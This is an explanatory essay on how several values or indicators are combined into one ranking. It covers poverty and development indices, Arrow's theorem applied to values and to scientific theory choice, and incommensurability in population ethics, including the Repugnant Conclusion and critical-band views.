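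Because the method records only whether a household falls below each cutoff, it works even with indicators that have no meaningful distances between categories, such as types of toilet. But changes that don't cross a cutoff have no effect. A household where the most educated adult left school after five years scores the same on schooling as one where nobody went to school.

*Normative Choices in Measurement Design*, a book chapter that defends the method, sets out when the MPI can count as a measure of missing capabilities. People must generally want to reach the cutoffs, and the weights must be defensible. The one-third threshold helps because some people go without things by choice. A person who is underweight from fasting but lacks nothing else scores only 1/6, so does not count as poor.

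The chapter also contains a theorem about ranking individuals by what they lack. It assumes that every deprivation matters equally and that removing the same deprivation from two people never reverses their order. Given a few weaker conditions, the only possible method is to set a minimum number of deprivations, treat everybody below it as not poor, and rank everybody else by how many they have. The theorem supports counting deprivations but not the weights in the global MPI, where nutrition counts three times as much as electricity.

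### When other weights change the result

Özekin (2024), in *Recalculation of the Human Development Index via Multiplicative Data Envelopment Analysis*, notes that critics have objected to the HDI's equal weights since 1990. How much the weights matter depends on which countries or groups are being compared. UNDP's own worked examples for 2023 include an easy case and a hard one:

| | Health | Education | Income | HDI |
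|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 0.775 | 0.534 | 0.582 | 0.622 |
| Benin | 0.628 | 0.396 | 0.550 | 0.515 |
| Men in Ecuador | 0.879 | 0.700 | 0.763 | 0.777 |
| Women in Ecuador | 0.887 | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.776 |

Nepal is ahead of Benin in all three dimensions, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. In Ecuador, men have higher incomes, while women have more schooling and slightly better health. (UNDP uses different life expectancy bounds for women and men, because women tend to live longer.) Men lead by 0.001 with equal weights, but women lead if the weight on income falls from a third to below about 0.3, with the rest split equally between health and education. Sen's intersection approach would leave the two groups unranked unless everyone agreed that income deserves a weight of at least about 0.3.

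In 2014, Alkire and Maria Emma Santos tested the MPI by giving each dimension in turn half the weight and the other two a quarter each. The order of countries changed little, but the same change in weights can alter who counts as poor. Before it gets electricity, Rosa's family scores 0.375 if either health or the standard of living has half the weight. If education does, the family scores only 0.25 and does not count as poor.

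Özekin's alternative, data envelopment analysis, avoids fixed weights. In its usual form, it scores each country using the weights that give that country its highest score. No government can complain that the weights are unfair to it, and a country that does better than another on every measure still scores at least as high. But the method can give a country's very poor result so little weight that it barely affects the score, which is the opposite of what UNDP wanted from the geometric mean.

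### Four measures of the same people in Delhi

A November 2017 survey in Delhi shows how much the choice of measure can matter for individuals. Economists interviewed 510 people in slum resettlement colonies and neighboring middle-income areas, then compared them by income and spending, life satisfaction, a version of the MPI, and equivalent income. Equivalent income, which applies the idea of a reference bundle, is the income that a person would find just as good as their present situation if they also had the best possible health, education, housing and so on.

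The measures often ranked people differently. The economists calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put people in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The poverty index's correlation with income or spending was only 0.10 to 0.22. Its correlation with equivalent income was about 0.6, partly because the economists calculated both from the same indicators.

The measures also differed on who was worst off. In the versions of the poverty index with three or four dimensions, the bottom tenth had less than one year of schooling on average. Equivalent income tended to put people with poor health at the bottom and gave schooling almost no weight. The economists had estimated how much people valued each good from how closely it was associated with life satisfaction, and people with more schooling were not noticeably more satisfied.

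The economists attribute this result to adaptation, Sen's worry that deprived people learn to be content with little. This fits the data, since many respondents were poor but satisfied. But satisfaction is not the same as what people value on reflection, so the result is stronger evidence against this way of estimating equivalent income than against the idea itself. A survey that asked people what they would give up for more schooling might have shown that they value it highly.

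Equivalent income also often ranked one person below another who had less of the relevant goods, which violates dominance. Fleurbaey's theorem shows that some violations are unavoidable when people have different values. But the Delhi estimates rest on the assumption that everyone in the same social group had the same preferences. Within such a group, dominance should hold as long as every good counts in a person's favour, so some of the violations probably come from the estimates rather than from respect for people's values. The poverty index satisfied dominance among the people it counted as poor.

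The poverty index had its own weakness, in that the measured poverty rate depended on which dimensions were included. With three dimensions, 36 per cent of respondents were poor. When the economists added employment, the figure fell to 18 per cent, and when they added safety and air quality, it fell to 16 per cent. The respondents' circumstances were the same, but each new dimension reduced the weight on education. With three equally weighted dimensions, a person with no schooling reaches the one-third threshold on that ground alone, but with four the person needs some other deprivation as well. This affected the results because more than a quarter of the respondents had no formal education.

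### One index or a table

Some economists would rather not combine the indicators. Ravallion argued in 2011 that poverty researchers should publish separate measures, because a single index needs weights that nobody knows how to justify. A health minister and an education minister can each find what they need in a table of life expectancy, school enrolment and income, and the table does not imply that a year of life is worth $58.

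Sen was sceptical of the HDI at first. He later recalled that Mahbub ul Haq, the economist who launched it, persuaded him that only another single number could compete with national income for the public's attention. This argument about publicity would justify almost any simple index that was not too misleading. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* takes such considerations seriously. When Mexico began to develop an official poverty measure in 2001, for example, its expert committee required the measure to be technically sound, easy to describe and consistent with common-sense ideas of poverty.

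The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit give a reason for aggregating that is unrelated to publicity. According to the chapter, they argue in *Disadvantage* (2007) that governments cannot divide a budget without "some sort of overall assessment of disadvantage". They also want governments to break up clusters of disadvantage, where the same people do badly in many ways. A table with one column for each indicator does not show these clusters. Suppose that in each of two villages, half the households are deprived in nutrition and half in years of schooling. In the first village they are the same households, and in the second they are different ones. The table would be identical for both villages. But if households are of equal size and have no other deprivations, the first village has an MPI of ½ × ⅓, or about 0.17, and the second has an MPI of zero.

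A table could show the difference without any weights if it had a column for the share of households that lack both. With ten indicators, though, there are 1,023 possible combinations of deprivations, and a table of them all would be too long for a minister to read. The MPI summarises the overlaps, and researchers can still break the result down by indicator to see what poor people lack. But it can also miss hardship, since it is zero for the second village, where half the households have someone who is undernourished.

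UNDP combines three dimensions of development in the HDI but reports nature separately, in a Nature Relationship Index that its 2026 report introduced for 152 countries and territories. Countries with low and very high human development have almost the same average score on the new index, 0.62 and 0.61. Because UNDP publishes the two indices side by side, readers can see this similarity without UNDP having to decide how many years of life a healthier environment is worth.

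## Arrow's theorem with values in place of voters

UNDP can average health, education and income because it first gives each of them a score between 0 and 1. A minister who compares three policies by liberty, equality and prosperity may have nothing so precise, and may know only which policy does better in each respect. One way to combine three rankings is to treat them as three ballots, so that one policy ranks above another if it is ahead in most of the values. Suppose the rankings are:

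| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | A | B | C |
| Equality | B | C | A |
| Prosperity | C | A | B |

A is ahead of B in liberty and prosperity, B is ahead of C in liberty and equality, and C is ahead of A in equality and prosperity, so the overall ranking goes in a circle. If the minister compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, C wins, but if the minister starts with B and C, A wins. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in voting in 1785.

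Some people do have circular preferences. In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The first beat the second by 39 votes to 23, the second beat the third by 57 to 5, and the third beat the first by 33 to 29. Seventeen students individually had circular preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), May explained this by proposing that people prefer whichever option is better by more criteria. The other 45 students ranked the partners consistently, so most of them must not have been just counting traits.

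### The theorem and its proof

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that majority rule is not the only voting method with a problem of this kind. With values in place of voters, his conditions on a method for combining rankings are:

1. **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for every possible pattern of rankings. Three policies can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties, so three values allow 13³ = 2,197 patterns.
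2. **Complete ranking:** the overall ranking may contain ties but no gaps or circles.
3. **Dominance:** an item that is ahead of another in every value ranks above it overall.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how two items compare overall depends only on how they compare with each other in each value.
5. **No dictator:** there is no single value such that any item ahead in that value always ranks higher overall.

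If there are at least three items and a finite number of values, no method meets all five conditions.

The proof shows that the first four conditions produce a dictator. A group of values is decisive if an item that is ahead in all of them always ranks higher overall. Dominance makes the group of all values decisive. The proof then shrinks this group in two steps.

The first step shows that if a group of values determines the ranking of one pair when all the other values oppose it, the group determines the ranking of every pair. Suppose A ranks above B overall when A is ahead in every value in the group and behind in every other value. Now suppose the order is A, B, C in every value in the group, while in the others B comes first and A and C follow in either order. A ranks above B by assumption, and B ranks above C by dominance, so A ranks above C. By independence, B's position cannot affect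 how A compares with C. A therefore ranks above C whenever it is ahead in the group's values, regardless of how the two are ordered in the other values. Similar reasoning covers the remaining pairs.

The second step uses the minister's three policies. Suppose liberty and equality together are decisive. B is ahead of C in both, so B ranks above C overall. If A also ranks above C, then liberty is decisive by the first step, because A is ahead of C only in liberty. If A does not rank above C, then C is at least as good as A, so B ranks above A. Equality is then decisive by the first step, because B is ahead of A only in equality. Any larger decisive group can be split in the same way until only one value is left.

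If liberty is the dictator, it trumps the other values in Griffin's sense, so a policy that is slightly better for liberty ranks above one that is far better for equality and prosperity. Such priority is implausible for most values. It has some defenders in science, where a strict empiricist might rank theories by how well they fit the data and use simplicity only to break ties. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, objects that data contain errors, so the theory that fits them most closely is not always the best.

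### Can the rankings vary?

The philosopher Susan Hurley objected in the 1980s that an unrestricted domain makes no sense for moral values. A voter who prefers A could have preferred B, so a voting method has to handle both preferences. But if one fully described policy protects more liberty than another, it could not have protected less, so a method for combining values does not have to handle the reverse ranking.

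The same objection arose when Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to science. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there are many acceptable ways to weigh these criteria but no single correct one. Okasha pointed out that if scientists know only how the theories rank by each criterion, and Arrow's conditions are reasonable, there is no acceptable way. Morreau (2015) replied that the theories' ranking by some criteria is fixed. If one theory is simpler than another, no experiment could have made it less simple, so a method for choosing between them does not have to work for rankings that reverse their order of simplicity.

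In *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha accepts this point about simplicity but denies that it removes the threat. With different data, the same theories could have ranked in any order of accuracy, and economists have proved versions of Arrow's theorem for many restricted sets of patterns. Okasha reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark for two criteria, one fixed and one free to vary, when neither contains ties. Some methods then meet Arrow's other conditions, but among any three theories, one criterion alone settles the ranking of at least one pair.

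To avoid this, a method would have to treat every conflict between the two criteria as a tie. Suppose the order is 1, 2, 3 by simplicity and 2, 3, 1 by accuracy. Theory 1 would then tie with both of the others, although theory 2 beats theory 3 by both criteria. With three theories, putting the simplest first and ranking the other two by accuracy does meet the conditions. Neither criterion is a dictator under this method, but few scientists would put the simplest theory first however badly it fitted the data.

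Public policy also mixes fixed and variable rankings. The text of a law may determine how much liberty it allows, but its effect on prosperity depends on facts that the minister does not yet know. UNDP likewise needs a formula that will work whatever next year's figures are. Hurley's objection is strongest when someone compares a few completely described outcomes and does not need a method for any other case.

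Even then, some versions of the theorem use only the actual rankings. Robert Parks published one in 1976, and Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng independently published another. These versions replace independence with neutrality, which requires two pairs of items to compare in the same way overall if they show the same pattern of rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why neutrality is unattractive for voters. A transfer from Peter to Paul produces the same pattern of selfish preferences whether Peter is rich and Paul is poor or the other way around, but the two transfers are not equally good.

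This reply is less convincing when the voters are values, because equality can be one of those values. Hedden and Muñoz propose that overall comparisons depend only on how things compare in each dimension. If so, neutrality fails only if those comparisons include more than order, such as how far ahead one item is.

### Information from other items

Independence stops the comparison between two policies from depending on what else is on the list. The Borda count, a voting method named after one of Condorcet's contemporaries, violates it by awarding points for each position. Suppose A is ahead of B in liberty, and B is ahead of A in equality and prosperity. With two points for first place and one for second, B wins by 5 to 4. An official who favours A then adds two policies that are worse than A in every respect:

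| | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | A | C | D | B |
| Equality | B | A | C | D |
| Prosperity | B | A | C | D |

A now wins by 10 to 9, although neither A nor B has changed. A defender of the method could say that B's last place in liberty suggests it is much worse than A in that respect. But C and D might differ only trivially from A, and B might be only slightly worse than they are.

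Another argument for independence is that methods without it encourage voters to misreport their preferences. This argument does not apply to values, which have no preferences to misreport. But the results can still be manipulated, as the official's additions to the list show.

Grades provide more information than an order but don't measure exact distances. If a policy is excellent for liberty, good for equality and poor for prosperity, its middle grade is "good". For an odd number of values, ranking by the middle grade meets all of Arrow's conditions once restated for grades. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a shared set of verdicts to avoid Arrow's impossibility result when comparing scientific theories. Boyer Kassem (2026) continues the discussion in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*.

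Combining values by their middle grade has two weaknesses. A policy that is excellent for liberty and fair for equality and prosperity ties with one that is fair for liberty and equality and poor for prosperity, although the first is better on two values and equal on the third. The method also assumes that "good" marks the same level for liberty as for equality. If the standards behind the grades can differ freely between values, a result close to Arrow's applies again.

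### Units and zeros

In 1970, Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework from rankings to scores. Arrow's independence condition requires that a comparison of two items ignore all other items and use only the two items' order on each value. Sen kept the first requirement and relaxed the second. The possible ways of combining scores then depend on what the scores mean, because a ranking should not change when someone measures the same thing in different units.

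| What the scores show | A rule that meets Arrow's other conditions |
|---|---|
| Only the order in each value | none |
| Sizes of differences within each value, with no common unit | none |
| Sizes of differences, with a common unit | weighted sum |
| Whether a level of one value is higher than a level of another | ranking by the weakest value |
| Amounts above a true zero, with no common unit | weighted product |

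The second row shows that cardinal scales are not enough. An evaluator may know that A's lead over B in liberty is twice B's lead over C, but not whether it is larger than B's lead in equality. When an outcome affects several people in several ways, *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* finds that the possibilities depend on comparability across dimensions as well as across people.

Weighted products work without a common unit because changing the unit of one value multiplies every item's result by the same amount. Suppose a city has two plans for a piece of land:

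| | Families housed | Wetland restored | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River plan | 20 | 9 hectares | 29 | 180 |
| Housing plan | 30 | 5 hectares | 35 | 150 |

A hectare is 100 ares. If the city measures the wetland in ares, the sums become 920 and 530, which reverses their order. The products become 18,000 and 15,000, so the river plan's product is still a fifth larger.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, describe a 1997 theorem by Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark for cases where every value has a true zero and no score is negative. In these cases, the only continuous rules that respect dominance and give a complete ranking are weighted products, which raise each score to a power that acts as its weight and then multiply the results. The theorem does not determine the weights. If the city squares the number of families to give housing twice the weight of wetland,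 the housing plan wins by 4,500 to 3,600.

The Human Development Index is a product of this kind with equal powers. UNDP's choice of maximums therefore doesn't affect the relative value of a year of life, since changing a maximum only changes the unit. Its choice of minimums does, because changing a minimum moves the zero. UNDP sets the zero for life expectancy at 20 years, although the true zero is no years of life.

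Okasha finds a similar rule in Bayesian reasoning, which ranks theories by multiplying two probabilities: how likely the theory was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence is if the theory is true. Suppose one theory has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and another has 0.3 and 0.5. The second ranks higher, because its product is 0.15 and the first's is 0.12. If the first theory's second probability were 0.4, its product would be 0.24 and it would rank higher, although each criterion would still order the theories the same way. The rule avoids Arrow's result because it uses the probabilities themselves, not only the order they put the theories in.

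Stegenga doubts that richer information convincingly solves the problem for theory choice in general, since scientists can often rank theories only roughly by simplicity or fruitfulness. Okasha agrees that it helps only in some cases. In those cases Kuhn's problem returns, because many rules meet Arrow's conditions and the conditions give no basis for choosing among them. D'Ambrosio and Hedden similarly think that words such as "healthier" are often vague for this reason.

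A common unit may also be hard to find. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, think it seems nonsensical to compare how much a person knows with how much pleasure they feel. They also think different values may need different kinds of scale. Pleasure might have a true zero, preference satisfaction might have meaningful differences but no true zero, and the contemplation of beauty might allow only a ranking.

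Anna Khmelnitskaya proved an impossibility theorem for such mixtures. Suppose the values fall into groups that cannot be compared with each other, and any scores are possible, including negative ones. If the ranking is complete, respects dominance and does not jump when scores change slightly, then one group alone determines the ranking, and the others do not even break ties. An evaluator can avoid this by accepting jumps, for example by giving one group strict priority and using the rest to break ties, but that brings back the problem of trumping.

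Hedden and Nebel prefer to reject the theorem's assumption about how measurement limits aggregation. The city's choice suggests why this is reasonable. Suppose a planner judges that restoring a hectare of wetland is worth housing five families. If someone measures the land in ares instead, the value per are is a twentieth of a family's housing, and the ranking stays the same. The planner's judgement is about land and homes, so it does not depend on which numbers describe them. The same response also avoids Arrow's impossibility result, but the planner still has to defend the figure of five.

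### Allowing gaps

Those who believe in incommensurability can instead give up the requirement of a complete ranking. The second step of the proof then fails, because A and C may be unranked. In that case neither liberty nor equality alone determines how a pair is ranked, so the decisive group does not have to shrink further.

Weymark proved in 1984 that what remains is an oligarchy, a group of values that together determine the ranking except when there are ties within the group. An item ahead on all of the group's values ranks higher overall, but two items are unranked if one is ahead on some of these values and behind on others. Values outside the group can matter only when there are ties within it. If the group contains only one value, that value is a dictator. Treating unranked pairs as tied does not avoid this kind of result. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that a similar oligarchy arises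 when every pair is either ranked or tied, but A need not tie with C when A ties with B and B ties with C.

If the method treats all values alike, every value belongs to the oligarchy. Weymark showed that, with the stronger form of dominance, the only remaining rule is dominance itself. Dominance leaves all three of the minister's policies unranked, and it ranks fewer pairs as the number of values grows. If each value were equally likely to favour either of two items, independently of the others, dominance would rank one pair in four with three values but only one in 512 with ten. Real values are often positively correlated, as health and schooling are across countries, so dominance usually ranks more pairs than this.

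D'Ambrosio and Hedden object to treating all values alike. Fairness requires treating voters equally, but it gives no reason to count liberty and prosperity equally if one matters more. If liberty matters more, however, an evaluator who knows only how the options rank on each value cannot reflect this by giving liberty a larger weight. Under Arrow's other conditions, the evaluator can favour liberty only by leaving other values out of the oligarchy, so that they can only break ties.

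Sen's range of weights can rank pairs that dominance leaves unranked, such as Clara and Ben, because it uses the sizes of differences. Weymark's result therefore limits partial rankings based only on order, but not partial rankings in general.

### When a weighted sum is justified

A common unit makes a weighted sum possible but doesn't require one. Multi-attribute utility theory, set out in Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), gives conditions under which a sum correctly represents someone's ranking. The main one is preferential independence, which requires that when two options are the same in some respects, the levels they share don't affect how they compare. Suppose two lives contain equal pleasure, but one has more knowledge and the other more friendship. If the first is better when both contain a lot of pleasure, it must also be better when both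 contain very little.

Gérard Debreu proved the central result in 1960. If preferential independence holds for every selection of values, at least three values matter, and the ranking is complete and has no sudden jumps, then each value can be scored so that the ranking follows the total score. With only two values, the result requires a further condition on trade-offs. Moore's organic unities can violate preferential independence. For example, if knowledge is worthless without pleasure but friendship still has value, more knowledge may outweigh more friendship in a pleasant life but not in a joyless one.

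The scores in Debreu's result can be adjusted versions of the original measurements. The square-root rule, which favours balanced lives, is a sum of adjusted scores. A weighted product of positive scores gives the same ranking as such a sum, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Adding the original scores requires the further assumption that each extra point of a value counts the same, however much of it there already is.

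Choices that involve risk require a stronger condition. Suppose one treatment gives a patient an even chance of keeping both sight and hearing or losing both. A second treatment is certain to save exactly one of the two, with an even chance of each. Both treatments give the patient a 50% chance of keeping each sense, so any weighted sum gives them the same expected value. A patient could reasonably prefer the second treatment to avoid the risk of losing both senses, but no weighted sum can represent that preference.

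These results also assume that the evaluator can already rank every combination of values. Analysts find the weights by asking how much of one value the evaluator would give up to gain some of another. But an evaluator may be unable to say whether law or music would be the better career, even after a small rise in the lawyer's pay. That evaluator has no exact answer to the analysts' question, and the theory cannot provide one.

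## Ranking outcomes that affect many people

An evaluator who cannot say whether law or music would be the better career for one person may still have to judge a policy that moves thousands of people from one to the other. The policy may also clearly help or harm other people. Whether the outcomes with and without the policy can be ranked overall depends on how the incomparabilities within individual lives combine.

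### From one weighted sum to a set of them

The best-known answer for people whose good is completely ordered is a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person ranks lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability, by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, and that society does too. It also assumes a form of the Pareto principle: if everybody ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does society. It follows that society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with no negative weights.

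These assumptions are demanding because they rule out some preferences for equality. Suppose one coin toss will cure either both Ana and Ben or neither, and another will cure exactly one of them. If each cares only about their own health, each is indifferent between the tosses, because both give them the same chance of a cure. Society must then be indifferent too, even though only the first toss guarantees that Ana and Ben will end up equal. The theorem also does not determine the weights. Ben's weight depends on the scale chosen for his utilities, which his preferences do not determine.

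*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) drops the assumption that people can rank every pair of lotteries. A person's ranking may be incomplete because they can't decide, or because an observer knows only part of what they prefer. Each person has a set of utility functions, and finds one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. Society also has such a set. If society respects unanimous rankings and a technical condition holds, each of society's functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set.

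Society's ranking can be more or less complete than its members' rankings. A planner could choose one utility function for each person whose ranking is incomplete, add up the functions and rank every outcome. But if society ranks only the pairs of outcomes on which everyone agrees, its ranking may be incomplete even when each person's ranking is complete.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026) are concerned about the first possibility in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*. If some citizens prefer one policy and the others cannot compare the two, the Pareto principle does not apply. Yet no citizen judges the second policy to be at least as good as the first, and Kurata and Nakamura require that society not judge it so either. They prove that society must then have a weighted sum for every combination of individual functions, provided there is some pair of outcomes that all the functions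 rank the same way. A planner can therefore no longer make two outcomes comparable by leaving out a combination that ranks them differently from the rest.

### How a gap swallows a certain gain

Suppose a person's well-being consists of health and knowledge, and any weight on health from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, with the rest going to knowledge. One outcome is better than another only if its total is higher on every acceptable weight. Lena's health falls from 8 to 2 and her knowledge rises from 2 to 8. If the weight on health is *w*, this change is worth 6 − 12*w*, which ranges from +1.2 when *w* is 0.4 to −1.2 when *w* is 0.6. Omar gains as many points in health as in knowledge, so his gain is worth that number on any weight.

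| Change | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 | Compared with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's move alone | +1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | unranked |
| Lena's move and 1 for Omar | +2.2 | +1 | −0.2 | unranked |
| Lena's move and 2 for Omar | +3.2 | +2 | +0.8 | better |

Omar is certainly better off with an extra point, and if nothing else changed, the outcome would be better too. With Lena's move, this gain no longer makes the outcome better. A gain of 2 still would, because her move can take away at most 1.2.

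The band widens in proportion to the number of people who make the same move. Ten people make it run from −12 to +12, and a thousand from −1,200 to +1,200. A cure worth 8 points to each of 100 patients adds 800 on any weight, but 700 people who make Lena's move could subtract 840, which is enough to leave the outcomes unranked. If one person gains 2 points for each person who moves, however, the gains also grow in proportion, and the outcome is better whether there are two people or two million. Gaps matter most when a policy changes many lives and clearly benefits only a few.

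### Two people who swap lives

Moves in opposite directions can cancel out. Nebel (2019), in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction*, imagines identical twins, Cat and Dana. One could be a great philosopher and the other a great artist, and neither life is better than the other or equally good. In the first outcome, both have asthma. In the second, they have swapped lives, asthma included. In the third, they have swapped lives and neither has asthma. Scores like Lena's give the same pattern:

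| | Cat | Dana | Total on any acceptable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | (8, 2) | (2, 8) | 10 |
| Second outcome | (2, 8) | (8, 2) | 10 |
| Third outcome | (2.1, 8.1) | (8.1, 2.1) | 10.2 |

Nebel argues that the first two outcomes are equally good, because they contain the same two lives and an impartial judge should not mind who leads which. The third is better for both twins than the second, so it is a better outcome than the second, and therefore than the first. But it is not better than the first for Cat, whose change is worth anything from −1.1 to +1.3, and the same is true of Dana. One outcome can therefore be better than another without being better for anyone. This contradicts the "person-affecting restriction", which many philosophers had thought uncontroversial when the same people exist in both outcomes.

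Kurata and Nakamura's principle implies the opposite. Neither twin finds the third outcome at least as good as the first, so society cannot rank it at least as good either. The totals in the table use the same weight for both lives, but if Cat's health has a weight of 0.6 and Dana's 0.4, the change from the first outcome to the third is worth −2.2. Allowing every such combination of weights makes sense for a planner who must defer to two undecided people. It makes less sense for an evaluator who is unsure how much health matters in anyone's life and so has no reason to weight the twins' health differently.

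### Greedy neutrality

The swallowing of gains and losses first drew attention in a debate about creating people. Many share the intuition that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, unless the person's life would be terrible or, perhaps, extremely good. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, finds the intuition attractive but argues that we must reject it.

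Neutral additions cannot all be equally as good as no addition. If adding someone at a low level and adding the same person at a higher level were both equal to adding nobody, they would be equal to each other, but the higher level is plainly better. Neutrality over a range of levels must therefore be incommensurability. Broome's objection to this view works as follows, with numbers from Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*:

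| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| World B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| World C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose that levels 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range. Then B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because Cain gains more than Eve loses and the result is more equal. So C is not worse than A, since if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. But moving from A to C makes Eve worse off, which is bad, and adds Cain, which is supposed to be neutral. A bad thing and a neutral thing should add up to something bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out the badness of the loss.

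The arithmetic is the same as in Lena's case. Critical-band utilitarianism, which Nebel (2015) examines in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, subtracts a critical level from each person's well-being and adds up the results. One world is at least as good as another only if its total is at least as high for every critical level in a band. If the band runs from 0 to 5, Cain's existence at level 3 is worth between −2 and +3. Eve loses 1, so the change from A to C is worth between −3 and +2, and the worlds are unranked.

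Broome worries mainly about what this implies in practice for climate change, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people over the centuries and also to alter how many people are ever born. The more two populations differ, the wider the band, so he thinks that a greedy neutrality would probably cancel out the badness of the deaths and leave climate change neither good nor bad. He finds this absurd and concludes that at most one level of well-being is neutral. The drawback is that the value of future people then counts in every decision and may outweigh everything else, although nobody knows even whether climate change will raise or lower their number. Broome suggests that part of the intuition might still hold as a claim about duty: a couple may do nothing wrong by remaining childless, even if having a child would be better.

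Rabinowicz defends the neutral range. A defender can say that "neutral" is misleading, because Lena's move may be good or bad by as much as 1.2. It is then unsurprising that the move can outweigh a gain of 1, and the same applies to Cain. The results no longer seem paradoxical, but the intuition was useful because it let governments ignore their effects on population, and this defense gives that up.

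Lena's gap also has an explanation, a conflict between health and knowledge, that Cain's seems to lack. Broome objects that a world with an extra person just contains more of whatever makes lives valuable, so there are no rival values to weigh. Nebel agrees and proposes that two things are on a par only if each is better in some way. Adding a good life does not seem to make the world worse in any way. Being worse according to some critical level does not count. Nebel compares such a level to a pundit, whose low opinion of a president is not itself a way in which the president is worse. A defender might look for the conflict elsewhere. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, trace such gaps to the difficulty of deciding what makes a life valuable and the difficulty of comparing different people's welfare. But these are reasons to doubt where the critical level lies,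 and that doubt could equally well come from vagueness or ignorance.

### The continuum argument

Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" is the claim that, for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Total utilitarianism implies it because enough small amounts of well-being add up to any total. Arrhenius and Stefansson, in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto…*, point out that non-utilitarians face the problem too, since the two populations are assumed to be equal in every other respect that matters.

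The continuum argument reaches the conclusion by small steps. World A contains many people with excellent lives. In world B, lives are very slightly less good, but there are far more of them, so B seems better than A. World C compares to B as B does to A, and so on down to Z, where lives are barely worth living. If each world is better than the one before and "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A.

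Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin use similar sequences, such as one that leads from a short period of torture to a very long mild pain, to argue that "better than" is not transitive. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) replies with sequences that mix good and bad experiences. Anyone who gives up transitivity in response to them must say that something good is worse than something that is not good, which Nebel considers impossible. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield (2013) keeps transitivity and suggests that some options in the sequence are incommensurate. If world Q is not better than its predecessor P, we can't use the sequence to infer that Z is better than A.

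However, a proof by Handfield shows that a single break is not enough. Suppose that A is better than Z, and that every world except Q is better than the one before it. Then P is better than A, because only improvements lie between them, and Z is better than Q for the same reason. Since A is better than Z, it follows that P is better than Q after all. So there must be at least two breaks, and probably a whole zone of them.

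Parfit's solution has such a zone. The worlds in it are imprecisely equal to their neighbours, and the last world before it is better than any world beyond it, however many people the later world contains. Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, objects that some continuum arguments do not involve such absolute superiority. One begins with 1,000 people who lead upper-class lives, and each step adds one person and lowers everyone's quality of life very slightly. After about fifty steps, 1,050 people lead lower-class lives. This is surely not better than the original outcome, but an astronomical number of lower-class lives might well be. An ordinary gap would be enough to stop this argument, because nobody needs to deny that astronomical numbers could make the outcome better.

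### A gap that no number of people can close

An ordinary gap is not enough to block the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose that Q, with 2,000 people, is not better than P, but a version of Q with a million people would be. The argument can then use the larger version to continue the sequence. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, therefore hold that the gap must persist however many people Q contains. By contrast, two points for Omar were enough to close Lena's gap.

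A critical band can create a gap in the ranking that persists however large one population grows. Suppose again that the band runs from 0 to 5, and that people in P are at 5.1 and people in Q at 4.9. At a critical level of 5, each person in P adds 0.1 and each person in Q subtracts 0.1, so Q has the lower total whatever its size. At a critical level of 0, a large enough Q has the higher total. The two worlds therefore remain unranked even if P has a thousand people and Q has trillions, although quality of life differs by only 0.2.

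This is hard to reconcile with the premise of the chaining argument for parity, that a small change in one dimension cannot make comparable items incomparable. Chang uses the premise against those who think that P and Q are incomparable. A world with as many people as Q and the same quality of life as P is clearly better than P. Q differs from this intermediate world only in having a slightly lower quality of life, so Q must be comparable with P too. But if Q has trillions of people, the intermediate world is enormously better than P, and a slight loss of quality removes its entire advantage. A believer in persistent parity must accept that a small change can remove an advantage of any size, while maintaining that it can never make comparable items incomparable. Someone who found the premise plausible because small changes should make only small differences can no longer rely on that reason.

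Chang replies that the premise was never meant to hold everywhere. A large enough improvement sometimes ends parity, as when a big raise makes one of two careers better, but some combinations of quantity and quality have a significance that further quantity does not alter. For example, 65 years of excruciating torture and 70 years of slightly milder torture both leave a person unable to live anything like a normal life. Chang considers them on a par and thinks that more years would make no difference. Similarly, a vast population at subsistence level is on a par with a somewhat smaller population of lower-class lives, and adding more people to the vast population would not change this.

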